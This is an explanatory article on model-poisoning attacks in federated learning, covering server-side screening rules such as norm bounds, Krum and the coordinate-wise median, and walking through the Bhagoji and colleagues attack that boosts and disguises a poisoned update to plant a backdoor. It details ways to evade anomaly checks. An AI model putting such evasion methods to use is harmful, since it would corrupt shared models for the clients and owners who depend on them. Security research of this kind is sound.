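# Stealth versus damage in federated learning: what a poisoned update can still do after passing the server's checks

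## How a server screens client updates, and what the attacker must trade away

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each owner, or client, might be a phone, a hospital or a bank. It trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them with those from other clients. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. Its motivating example was the phone. Everything a person types would help to train a next-word predictor, but that includes passwords and private messages, which a company may have good reason not to copy to its data center. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard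 keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank among the systems that use federated learning.

The server can't observe training on the clients, so a malicious client can send a harmful update in place of an honest one, which is called poisoning. The server can screen updates with fairly simple statistics, and an attacker usually has to reduce the harm to pass. How much harm remains depends on the screen, and even more on the kind of harm the attacker wants to cause.

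### One round of training

At the start of round $t$ the server holds a model with parameters $w_t$, a list of perhaps several million numbers. It picks some clients at random and sends them $w_t$. Client $k$ trains the model for a few passes over its own data, arrives at new parameters, and returns the difference between the new parameters and the old. This difference, $\Delta_k$, is the client's update. The server then averages the updates, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of training examples $n_k$:

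$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_k n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves each round; it is 1 in the simplest case. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines many updates into one change. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the plain average was the only rule in practical use as of 2021.

The clients' data never reach the server, so the server cannot inspect labels for errors or repeat a client's training to verify the result. Because updates leak information about the data behind them, many designs also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol in which clients mask their updates so that the server recovers only the sum. Most of the checks described below need the separate updates, so they don't work with secure aggregation. A limit on length is the exception. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues,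 2021) describes a system in which each client proves cryptographically that its hidden update is short enough.

Honest updates also vary considerably in length and direction, because one person's photographs or typing habits are not a representative sample of everyone's. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues argue in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that to benefit from diverse users, a server has to accept local models that are inaccurate and far from the shared one. An attacker can hide a poisoned update within this variation.

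### What the attacker wants and what the attacker controls

An untargeted attack is meant to lower the shared model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A targeted attack is meant to make the model err on chosen inputs while it stays accurate elsewhere. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' running example, the model should label green cars as birds and get everything else right. This backdoor works on unmodified pictures, so any photo of a green car can set it off. Other backdoors need a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to a picture before the model classifies it.

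Shejwalkar and colleagues reserve "targeted" for attacks on specific inputs or classes, and "backdoor" for attacks on inputs with some property or trigger. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) uses the two words as synonyms. In this broader usage, the backdoor is the wrong behavior that a targeted attack plants.

The two groups also disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are easier to detect. Sun and colleagues think untargeted attacks are, because they lower overall performance. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply, in effect, that a small drop is invisible without a reference point, because a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that 85% was possible. Both seem right, since a collapse in accuracy is easy to notice but a loss of three points may not be.

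Attackers also differ in what they control. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples on a client's device, for instance by flipping their labels, and the client's software trains on them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and writes the update directly, which gives them much more freedom. If a neural network contains the function $\max(x, y)$, for example, its gradient there is always 0 or 1 whatever the training data, but an attacker who writes the update directly can put in any number. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious clients to reach 50% success on the backdoor with model poisoning, and 400 with data poisoning.

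### The checks

The simplest check is the norm bound. The server fixes a maximum length $M$ and shrinks any longer update to fit:

$$\Delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

The bars denote Euclidean length. Sun and colleagues point out that rejecting long updates instead would make no difference against an attacker who knows $M$, because that attacker will never send anything longer. The acceptance region, the set of updates that a defense lets through unaltered, is here a ball of radius $M$ around zero, regardless of what the other clients send.

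A second check compares each update with the rest. In the version of Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, the server finds the smallest and largest distance from the suspect update to any other, $R^{\text{low}}$ and $R^{\text{high}}$, and the smallest and largest distance between any two of the others, $H^{\text{low}}$ and $H^{\text{high}}$. The suspect passes if

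$$\max\{\,|R^{\text{high}} - H^{\text{low}}|,\; |R^{\text{low}} - H^{\text{high}}|\,\} < \kappa$$

for a threshold $\kappa$ that the server sets. Suppose honest updates lie between 4 and 6 apart. A suspect whose distances also run from 4 to 6 scores 2. One whose distances run from 5 to 9 scores 5. But a suspect that sits between 2.5 and 3 from everybody scores 3.5, so an update can also fail by being too close to the middle of the crowd.

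Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, introduced, replaces the average altogether. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant who may behave in any way at all.) They first showed that no fixed weighted sum, averages included, withstands even one such participant. The natural repair is to adopt the single update closest to all the others, and it fails against two colluders: one sends a vector far away, which drags the center of the group toward it, and the other sends exactly that center and wins. Krum therefore ignores distant vectors. With $n$ updates, of which at most $f$ are malicious, update $i$ gets the score

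$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } n-f-2} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

and the update with the lowest score becomes the whole aggregate. The guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, as well as honest updates that do not scatter too widely. With 30 updates and one suspected attacker, each score runs over an update's 27 nearest neighbors.

Krum lowers accuracy by discarding all updates but one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Shejwalkar and colleagues report an accuracy of 46.9% for Krum and 86.6% for the plain average, with 1,000 clients and no attack. Multi-Krum, a variant that repeats the selection and averages the selected updates, reaches 86.2%. Krum also gives the attacker an advantage, because a malicious update that is selected enters the model undiluted by honest ones.

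The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean work on one parameter at a time. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines the median as the middle of the clients' values for that parameter, and the trimmed mean as the average of the values left after dropping the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$. If four honest clients propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a parameter and the attacker proposes 50, the ordinary mean is 10.84. The median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean with one value cut from each end. If the attacker instead proposes 0.9, which doesn't stand out because an honest client proposed the same value, the median drops to 1.0, slightly below the honest average of 1.05.

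Finally, a server with its own labeled data can test how an update affects accuracy. In the test Bhagoji and colleagues describe, the server applies the update alone to the current model, measures accuracy on the held-out data, and compares it with the accuracy of the model that all the other updates would produce. The server flags the update as anomalous if its accuracy is lower by more than a threshold $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is too small, honest clients with unusual data fail too. The test cannot detect a change in how the model labels green cars if the held-out data contain none.

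### The attacker's problem

Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the acceptance region and $H(\delta)$ for the harm that a malicious update $\delta$ does once the server has aggregated it. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\delta}\; H(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \in \mathcal{A}$$

For a targeted attack, $H$ is high when the model gives the attacker's label to the backdoor inputs. For an untargeted attack, *Back to the Drawing Board* defines $H$ as the distance between the average of the honest updates and the aggregate that the server computes with the malicious updates included. This objective comes from a framework in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine*. It needs no separate constraint because it includes the aggregation rule, so an update that the server filters out adds nothing to the distance. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated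 Learning* also formulates untargeted attacks on four robust aggregation rules as optimization problems.

In the attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the attacker first trains the model to increase its error on good data, which gives a damaging direction for the update. The attacker then scales that direction by a range of factors and simulates the server's rule on each result. Small factors do almost no damage and large ones get the update rejected, so the best factor lies in between.

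This assumes the attacker knows the defense, as most of the research does to cover the worst case. The attacker does not need to see the other clients' updates and usually estimates them from clean data on the compromised devices.

That is the hard version, in which an update either lies in the region or does not. The soft version of Bagdasaryan and colleagues moves the constraint into the training objective as a penalty:

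$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

The first term of the attacker's loss measures errors on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. The second measures how unusual the update would be by the server detector's measure, and $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between the two. Bhagoji and colleagues also penalize the update's distance from the honest clients' average update in the previous round. In addition to summing the two objectives, they tried alternating between them.

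An update trained with a penalty may still fall outside the region the server accepts, and the attacker has to find a workable $\alpha$ by experiment. But the attacker can use a penalty against any detector whose suspicion score can be written as a formula, even when the boundary of the accepted region is hard to describe. If the server only limits the update's length to $S$, a hard constraint is easier to use. The attacker trains the backdoor without the constraint, then rescales the update to length exactly $S$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this rescaling works better than the penalty against detectors that check only the size of the weights, while the penalty gives higher backdoor accuracy against more sophisticated detectors.

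### One malicious client among thirty

Take 30 clients with equal weights, a server learning rate of 1, and a norm bound of 1. The server computes

$$\frac{1}{30}\left(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_{29} + \delta\right)$$

The malicious update $\delta$ has length at most 1, so its share of the average has length at most 1/30, about 0.033. That is the most by which the attacker can move the average in this round, compared with sending nothing. (Compared with an honest update of length 1 pointing the opposite way, the difference is 2/30.)

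Without the bound, an attacker who wants the average to equal some vector $u$ can send $30u - (\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_{29})$, which makes the average exactly $u$. This argument proves the result of Blanchard and colleagues on weighted sums. The attacker must know the other updates to do this exactly, but late in training the honest updates largely cancel, so sending $30u$ comes close. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. Lycklama and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, where one client of 30, selected in a single round, planted a backdoor by scaling its update by 30. A norm bound of 4 stopped this attack and three others designed to stay within the bound.

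How much 0.033 matters depends on how closely the honest clients' updates agree. Suppose each has length 1. If they all point the same way, they move the model by 29/30, and the attacker's effect is negligible by comparison. If they are mutually perpendicular, as very long lists of numbers with little in common roughly are, their sum has length $\sqrt{29}$, about 5.4, and they move the model by only 0.18. The attacker's effect is then nearly a fifth as large as theirs, and small effects can accumulate over many rounds.

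Real bounds are looser than the one in the example. Sun and colleagues also used 30 clients a round and tested bounds of 3, 5 and 10 at a stage where 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. To stay within these bounds, an attacker who scales by 30 must fit the whole backdoor into a change no longer than 0.1, 0.17 or 0.33 before scaling. One compromised client makes up 3.3% of such a round, which can be far more than the attacker's share of the whole client population.

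### Three measures of damage

Attack impact is a model's accuracy when trained without the attack minus its accuracy when trained under attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the highest accuracy each run reaches in any round, so a temporary collapse may not affect the result. Attack impact misses backdoors almost entirely, because a model that mislabels only green cars loses almost no accuracy on an ordinary test set.

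Backdoor accuracy is the share of backdoor inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. It does not measure damage on other inputs, and its reliability depends on the sample of backdoor inputs, which can be very small. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, scored each of their image backdoors on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of three photographs.

Bias is the distance between the server's aggregate and the average of the honest updates, $\lVert F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_{\text{honest}} \rVert$, where $F$ is the aggregation rule. Theorists favor it because they can bound it without knowing anything about the task, as *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) does for a variant of Multi-Krum. But bias ignores direction, so one shift can be harmless while another of equal length creates a working backdoor. It also covers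 only one round, so it doesn't measure whether successive shifts reinforce one another. According to *PoisonedFL* (2024), earlier untargeted attacks were weaker because they coordinated malicious clients within a round but not across rounds.

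## Alternating between the attack and the disguise: the 2018 experiment of Bhagoji and colleagues

A penalty on unusual updates makes the attacker give up some harm, but you can't work out how much from the formula alone. Bhagoji and colleagues measured it in a small experiment, published as a preprint in 2018 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Ten clients train an image classifier together. One of them is malicious and tries to make the shared model label a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker, using updates that would pass the server's checks.

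### Ten clients and one sandal

The picture comes from Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of clothing and footwear in ten classes, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The classifier is a three-layer neural network that reaches 91.7% accuracy when trained on one computer with all the data. In the experiment, ten clients each hold an equal random share of about 6,000 training images. All ten take part in every round, and training stops at 91% accuracy or after 40 rounds.

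Bhagoji and colleagues repeated the attacks on Adult Census, a set of more than 40,000 records from the 1994 US census. A small network predicts from each record whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, and gets 84.8% right. The attacker wants the model to classify one high earner as a low earner.

The malicious client works alone and cannot see what the other clients send in the current round. It has its own share of correctly labeled data, the sandal picture, and the shared model that the server sends out each round. The experiment measures success by the shared model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the label "sneaker" for that picture.

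Bhagoji and colleagues chose random shares of the data as the hard case for the attacker, because honest clients with similar data send similar updates and a poisoned one then stands out. This holds for checks that measure distances between updates, but random shares also give the attacker better information. The malicious client's own images are a fair sample of the server's validation data, so it can estimate how its update will do on the accuracy test, and last round's honest updates are a decent guide to this round's. With uneven data, honest updates would vary more, making a poisoned one easier to hide, but the attacker would know less about that variation. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

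### What counts as getting past the server

The server in this experiment can run the accuracy test and the test on the range of distances, neither of which is part of standard federated learning. Bhagoji and colleagues set the accuracy threshold $\gamma$ to 10%, which is generous. Late in training, when the model is at 91%, it lets through an update that on its own would pull accuracy down to 82%. (The inequality printed in the paper has its two terms the wrong way round. Read literally, it would pass a client whose update ruins the model and flag one whose update improves it; the explanation beside it has the order right.)

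They plotted the distance ranges of the malicious client and the honest clients and compared them round by round, without setting a value for the threshold $\kappa$. They also compared histograms of the individual parameter changes, which they treat as a qualitative check. Their criterion for passing is therefore definite for accuracy but looser for distance.

### Boosting the malicious part

Each of the ten clients has a weight of $\alpha = 1/10$ in the server's average, so averaging shrinks any change the attacker sends to a tenth of its size. The nine honest clients train on correctly labeled sandals. An attacker who simply trains on the wrong label and sends the result therefore has almost no effect.

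The malicious client gets around this by scaling up its update. It starts from the shared model $w_t$ and takes five steps of Adam, a common training algorithm, only on the sandal labeled "sneaker". This gives a small change $\tilde\delta$, and the client sends $\lambda\tilde\delta$ with $\lambda = 1/\alpha = 10$. Model replacement uses the same arithmetic, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues scale up an entire update, ordinary learning included, when the shared model has nearly converged, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues scale up only what the client learned from the sandal. Bhagoji and colleagues claim that replacing the whole model fails if done earlier in training. Their own attack works from the first rounds.

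After round 3 the shared model is already highly confident that the sandal is a sneaker, and its accuracy on everything else still converges to a good level. The attack also succeeds on the census data, but overall accuracy drops from 84.8% to about 80%, a loss that a server might notice without any special test.

Simpler methods did much worse. Adding mislabeled copies of the sandal to the client's data, without changing its software, had no effect on the shared model, even with 1,000 copies. Scaling up the update from that poisoned data damages the model, because the factor also multiplies the client's ordinary learning. The attacker can instead put the factor of 1/10 into the training objective and let the optimizer find a large enough update by itself. That succeeded in only 4 of 10 rounds. It also took about 2,000 steps a round, roughly four times as long as an honest client needs, and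 a server may well drop a client that is always late.

Plain boosting, however, does nothing to disguise the update. The malicious client's model never came within 10% of the shared model's accuracy, so the accuracy test would have caught it in every round. Its updates were also sparser than honest ones, with changes in a narrower range. The distances between its update and the others shrank from round to round, while those among honest clients stayed roughly constant, probably because the attacker had less left to change once the shared model had learned the wrong label.

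### One loss for the attack and the disguise

To hide, the attacker can add the server's tests to its own training objective. Bhagoji and colleagues minimize a sum of three terms:

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{target}}(w_t+\delta) \;+\; L_{\text{train}}(w_t+\delta) \;+\; \rho\,\lVert \delta - \bar\Delta_{t-1} \rVert$$

$L_{\text{target}}$ is the error on the sandal with its false label, and its weight $\lambda = 10$ takes the place of boosting. $L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary error on the client's 6,000 correctly labeled images. Those images resemble the server's validation data, so a low value means a good result on the accuracy test. The last term is the distance between the malicious update and $\bar\Delta_{t-1}$, the honest clients' average update in the previous round. The attacker cannot see the honest clients' updates in the current round, but it can calculate the previous round's average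 because it knows the shared model before and after that round and can subtract its own contribution.

An update that fits the data well can still be far from the honest ones, because a neural network can reach a similar error at many different parameter settings, some of them far apart. The distance term is meant to favor a nearby setting, but its weight is only $\rho = 0.0001$. The gradient of a Euclidean length has length 1 at any distance, so this term contributes a gradient of constant length 0.0001 and can decide the outcome only where the other two terms are almost flat.

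The attack with the joint loss made the model predict the wrong label, and the malicious client passed the accuracy test in 10 of 15 rounds, compared with none for plain boosting. The histogram of its parameter changes looked like an honest client's, and its distances fell close to the honest range. Bhagoji and colleagues appear to have applied the 10% threshold to a finished run in which the server had included every update. If so, the result doesn't show how well the attack would have worked if the server had rejected the five updates that failed the test.

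### Taking turns

Failing a third of the time is a poor result for an attacker whom the server might exclude after one offense. The cure that Bhagoji and colleagues propose, alternating minimization, uses nearly the same ingredients in a different order. Within each round the malicious client works on a private copy of the shared model:

1. It takes a step that lowers the error on the falsely labeled sandal, and records the resulting change $d$.
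2. It moves the copy by $10d$ instead of $d$.
3. From this new position it takes ten steps that lower the ordinary training error plus the distance penalty. The sandal's false label plays no part in these steps.
4. It returns to the first step and repeats the cycle, ten times in all, then sends the difference between the copy and the shared model it started from.

Separate steps give finer control over the balance between attack and disguise, according to Bhagoji and colleagues, and the joint loss makes the reason fairly clear. With the usual error function for classifiers, a training example pushes up the score of its label with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current confidence in that label. If the target term has a weight of 10, its push is $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ when the copy gives "sneaker" a confidence of 0.1, but only $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$ when confidence reaches 0.99. The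 attack therefore far outweighs the disguise at the beginning of a round and has almost no influence by the end. A larger weight makes the beginning worse, and a smaller one may leave the label unlearned.

An attacker who alternates between the attack and the disguise sets the balance by choosing how many steps each gets. The attack needs few steps because it targets a single picture, the sandal, while repairing the damage that a tenfold jump does to ordinary accuracy takes more. Bhagoji and colleagues found that giving the disguise more steps than the attack improved stealth while the false label survived. The order also helps, because the client always finishes with a stealth step before sending its update.

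The results are much better for the attacker. The malicious client's accuracy stays close to the shared model's, and the range of its distances follows the honest range and overlaps with it throughout. Bhagoji and colleagues call this complete stealth on both properties, although in their introduction they claim stealth only in "almost all rounds". Without the distance penalty, the histogram of parameter changes moves only part of the way toward an honest one.

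On the census data, alternating minimization led the shared model to give the wrong label a confidence of about 0.7, which is enough to decide between two classes. Overall accuracy stayed at 84%, compared with about 80% under plain boosting. When the attacker targeted ten Fashion-MNIST images instead of one, plain boosting got all ten misclassified but somewhat reduced the shared model's accuracy, and alternating minimization avoided that reduction.

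The disguise interferes little with the attack here, partly because half of it, the training-error term, also helps the attacker. Someone who plants a single false label needs the model to stay accurate on everything else, or its owner will discard it. For an attacker who wants general sabotage, the same term would work directly against that goal.

### The price in rounds

Stealth still hinders the attack in this experiment, mostly by slowing it down. The table gives the shared model's confidence in the false label at the end of the early rounds, as Bhagoji and colleagues report it. The columns marked "with estimate" are for a refined attack in which the attacker predicts what the honest clients will send.

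| Round | Plain boosting | Plain boosting, with estimate | Alternating | Alternating, with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 |

Without the estimate, the disguised attack reaches a confidence in round 4 slightly below what plain boosting reaches in round 3, so the delay is a little more than one round. It is uncertain whether the sandal counts as misclassified in between, because with ten classes a confidence of 0.34 may or may not be the highest. According to the paper's text, the disguised attack succeeds "with high confidence" from round 2, which doesn't fit the table's 0.17, or even its 0.47. The table also doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so a difference of a few hundredths probably means nothing, but the gap between 0.93 and 0.34 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

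In the basic attack, the malicious client chooses its update as if the others sent nothing, aiming for a shared model equal to $w_t$ plus its own share. But the honest clients also move the model in that round, which partly undoes the attack. The malicious client can compute an estimate of their next movement, $\hat\Delta$, by taking the change in the shared model since round $t'$, when it last took part, subtracting its own contribution, and dividing by the number of rounds in between. If every client takes part in every round, $\hat\Delta$ is the honest clients' combined movement in the previous round.

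The attacker then starts its training from $w_t + \hat\Delta$, where it expects the honest clients to move the model. This brings the disguised attack to 0.89 in round 3 and makes up about one round, nearly the whole delay. Plain boosting improves less because it has less room to improve.

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried subtracting $\lambda\hat\Delta$ from the finished update to cancel the honest clients' movement. That lowered the attack's success and hurt the shared model's convergence. When the estimate is good, the subtraction cancels the honest clients' learning along with their interference. It also makes the malicious update longer by ten times the estimated movement, so the method would be a poor way to hide the attack even if it worked.

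A delay of one turn hardly matters to a client that takes part in every round, but it matters much more to one that the server picks only occasionally. Bhagoji and colleagues ran a version with 100 clients in which the server drew ten at random in each of up to 50 rounds, so the malicious client could expect about five turns. If the disguise requires one extra turn, it delays the attack by about ten rounds of training here.

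Plain boosting still succeeded in that version, though the false label weakened in rounds with only honest clients and came back later. Alternating minimization also planted the label, but it raised the accuracy of the malicious client's own model by less than before. Each client now held about 600 images, too few to train a convincing disguise. Bhagoji and colleagues leave open whether the attacker could make up for the shortage by generating altered copies of its images.

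### Krum selects it and the median resists

Krum and the coordinate-wise median replace the plain average, so the attacker's update has to influence the outcome but doesn't have to pass a test. Bhagoji and colleagues tried both rules with the ten clients.

Krum uses a single update unchanged instead of averaging all ten, so a boosting factor of 2 was enough. It selected the disguised update in 26 of 40 rounds. The shared model learned the false label and still reached what Bhagoji and colleagues call good performance. The run lasted 40 rounds, the most they allowed, so the model apparently never reached 91% accuracy.

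Under Krum, the plainly boosted update was selected even more often, in 34 of 40 rounds, and the shared model's accuracy became extremely low. That would suit an attacker who wants to ruin the model, but it defeats the purpose of a targeted attack. The disguised update was selected in eight fewer rounds and left the model usable.

Krum prefers the malicious update even though it was not designed to resemble the others. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this to Krum's reliance on absolute distances, and an idealized case shows the problem. Suppose nine honest updates have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, and the malicious one is close to zero. The squared distance between two honest updates is 2, and between the malicious update and any honest one it is about 1. With one suspected attacker, Krum adds up the seven smallest squared distances for each update and selects the update with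 the lowest total. An honest update scores about $1 + 6 \times 2 = 13$, while the malicious one scores about 7 and is selected. Real honest updates share a common direction, especially when data is divided randomly, so the advantage is smaller, but a short update still has one. The range test does better in the same case because it also flags updates that lie unusually close to the rest.

Against the median, the attacker did best with no boosting ($\lambda = 1$). The shared model's confidence in the false label was close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, and the model stayed accurate. Boosting doesn't help because the median limits how far one client can move a parameter. Take one parameter and suppose the three middle values among the nine honest clients are 0.010, 0.012 and 0.016. Without the attacker, the median is 0.012. With a tenth value, the median becomes the average of the fifth and sixth.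 If the attacker sends 0.02, that average is 0.014, and if it sends 200, the average is still 0.014. Boosting therefore has no further effect once the attacker's value exceeds the next honest one, 0.016. Presumably the attack succeeds because small shifts in thousands of parameters, all favoring "sneaker", add up.

Alternating minimization, however, was not effective against the median, a result that appears only in the appendix. A plausible reason is that the stealth steps pull the malicious value toward the honest ones. In the same example, if they pull it to 0.013, the median moves only to 0.0125. This result limits the paper's claim that its attacks defeat both robust rules, because the disguised attack beat Krum but only the undisguised one beat the median. Bhagoji and colleagues did not show an update that beats the median and would also pass their accuracy test.

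### How far the result carries

The networks are tiny by current standards, and the attacker usually tries to teach the model only one exception among 60,000 images. That takes a small change, which is easy to hide. Teaching the model a false label for an entire class of images would be harder, because it would contradict thousands of honest examples in every round.

The server also never adjusts its tests, which the attacker knows and trains against. A server aware of alternating minimization might look for updates suspiciously close to the previous round's average, since one term in the attack pulls the malicious update toward it. With $\rho$ as small as 0.0001 the effect could be too faint to see, but Bhagoji and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test a plain norm bound, which limits boosting directly and matters a good deal for backdoors later on. Their evidence of stealth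 covers accuracy, pairwise distances and the histograms, but an attacker who has to satisfy many more statistics at once has a harder problem.

Bhagoji and colleagues did examine the finished model, using several standard methods that produce a heat map of the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier's decision. They applied these methods to the sandal, once with a model that ten honest clients had trained and once with a poisoned one, and found the maps almost impossible to tell apart by eye. They take this as evidence that such methods are fragile. It is weak evidence of stealth, because they looked at only one randomly chosen example. In their conclusion, they suggest that distances between whole distributions of parameter changes might make a better defense, and leave the idea for future work.

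### Later tests of the attack

Alternating minimization did much worse when later researchers used it as a baseline. In *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2021) compared it with their own attack on handwritten digits, using 50 clients, 10 of them malicious. The attacker wanted the model to relabel every digit, so that a 9 became an 8, an 8 became a 7, and so on. Under the plain average, alternating minimization produced the attacker's label in 8.8% to 12.5% of cases, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. Krum did not select the updates from alternating minimization in runs of 30, 50 or 70 rounds. When the attacker had full knowledge of the other clients' data and updates, the new attack produced the attacker's label in 87% to 90% of cases under the plain average.

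This task differs from the sandal one, which explains a good part of the failure. When the attacker wants every label changed, the ten stealth steps after each malicious step train the model on exactly the labels the attacker is trying to remove. The baseline may also not have been tested fairly. Wei and colleagues list a running time of 0.015 seconds for it, against 64 seconds for the strongest version of their own attack, and 0.015 seconds seems very little for a method that retrains a network in repeated cycles.

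In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defenses. Their version of alternating minimization uses several malicious clients to plant a backdoor with a trigger, so it adapts the 2018 attack rather than replicating it. Averaged over the defenses, with both even and uneven data, the model gave the attacker's label to 43.0% of triggered inputs on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and to 5.1% on the color photographs of CIFAR-10, where the network was larger.

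On CIFAR-10, the attack hardly planted the backdoor, and it lowered ordinary accuracy, which the disguise is meant to protect, from 71.2% to 58.2%. Most of that loss came in the runs where clients trained for a single pass per round. Where they trained for several passes, accuracy held up much better, but the backdoor still failed. A much simpler attack, which just mixes triggered and mislabeled pictures into the malicious clients' data, averaged a success rate of 73.3% on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR-10 against the same defenses.

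Zhang and colleagues attributed the weakness to tuning. Alternating minimization has a boosting factor, a distance weight, and separate step counts for the attack and the disguise, and settings that suit one data set may ruin training on another. They also noted, more generally, that too many evasion constraints can make an attack lose its impact. The method was among the slowest they tested, because the malicious client runs many passes in each round while the others run one. Bhagoji and colleagues rejected one of their own variants for a similar reason.

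The 43% and the 5% are averages over very different defenses, and over settings that a determined attacker would have tuned one by one, so they are a poor guide to the best that alternating minimization can do against a particular server. But they are evidence against treating the 2018 experiment as a general recipe. *Partner in Crime* (2024), a study of ways to strengthen targeted poisoning, supports the same conclusion. It reports that attacks which balance a poisoning loss against stealth losses get past Krum and Multi-Krum but have limited power to poison, and that the attacker has to readjust the weights on these losses for each pair of original and false labels.

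One response to such attacks is to add defenses beyond the server's tests. *FL-WBC* (2021) assumes that a poisoned update has already polluted the shared model, and puts the defense on the clients. In its experiments, the model recovered from the attack in fewer rounds and lost less accuracy than with the baseline defenses.

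## Hiding general sabotage inside the natural spread of honest updates

An untargeted attack, unlike one that plants a single false label, becomes harder to hide as it does more damage. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) proposes hiding the attack within the ordinary variation among honest clients' updates. If honest updates typically differ from their average by some amount, malicious updates can differ from it by the same amount without standing out.

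Their setting is distributed learning, in which one owner splits a data set at random among many machines to train faster. Honest updates vary less there than in federated learning, so a poisoned update can deviate less without standing out.

### A shift of z standard deviations

The attacker controls $m$ of the $n$ clients, and these $m$ clients cooperate. Each first trains honestly. For every parameter $j$, the attacker computes the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the resulting values, and all $m$ clients then send the same poisoned value:

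$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

The number $z$ is the same for all parameters. The compromised clients hold random shares of the same data as the other clients, so their own values give a fair estimate of the mean and the spread across all clients.

Baruch and colleagues work out how large $z$ can be for rules that treat one parameter at a time, such as the median and the trimmed mean. The poisoned value becomes the median if a majority of clients report that value or a more extreme one. The attackers supply $m$ of this majority, so they need

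$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - m$$

honest clients whose values happen to lie even further out. Baruch and colleagues assume that honest values follow a normal distribution, and write $\Phi(z)$ for the share of it that lies below $z$ standard deviations above the mean. Their preprint gives the limit as the largest $z$ for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n}$$

With 50 clients, 24 of them compromised, $s = 26 - 24 = 2$. The right-hand side is 48/50, or 0.96, so $z$ is 1.75.

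This formula counts the $s$ outlying clients out of all $n$, but they can only come from the $n-m$ honest ones. A reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (NeurIPS 2019) wrote the limit as $(n-m-s)/(n-m)$, and Zhang and colleagues give an equivalent form in their benchmark. With this limit, the same example gives 24/26, or 0.92, and $z$ drops to about 1.43.

In the experiments, 12 of 51 clients are malicious, so $s = 14$. The preprint's formula gives a $z$ of about 0.60 and the corrected one about 0.36. Baruch and colleagues used 1.5 on handwritten digits and 1 on CIFAR-10, where they had slightly fewer attackers. They justified 1.5 by citing their example, in which $z$ was 1.75 but the attackers controlled almost half the clients. By their own reasoning, 12 attackers with $z = 1.5$ don't control the median. If the honest values are normally distributed, the attackers can shift it by only about 0.4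 standard deviations, however large $z$ is, because even with all 12 malicious values at one extreme, the median of the 51 values is the 26th of the 39 honest ones.

The value 1.5 has outlived this justification. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still uses it to test a new system.

### Why the shifted update does not look like an outlier

Put the standard deviations $\sigma_j$ into one long vector $\sigma$. The poisoned update lies at a distance of $z\lVert\sigma\rVert$ from the honest mean. The average squared distance of an honest update from that mean is the sum of the variances:

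$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta_i - \mu \rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2 = \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$$

An honest update therefore typically lies about $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ from the mean, and the poisoned one lies $z$ times as far. At $z = 1$ the distances are equal, and at $z = 0.6$ the poisoned update is much closer to the mean than a typical honest one. Suppose a model has a million parameters, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. Then $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ is 1, and an attacker who shifts every parameter by 0.001 produces an update about as far from the mean as a typical honest one.

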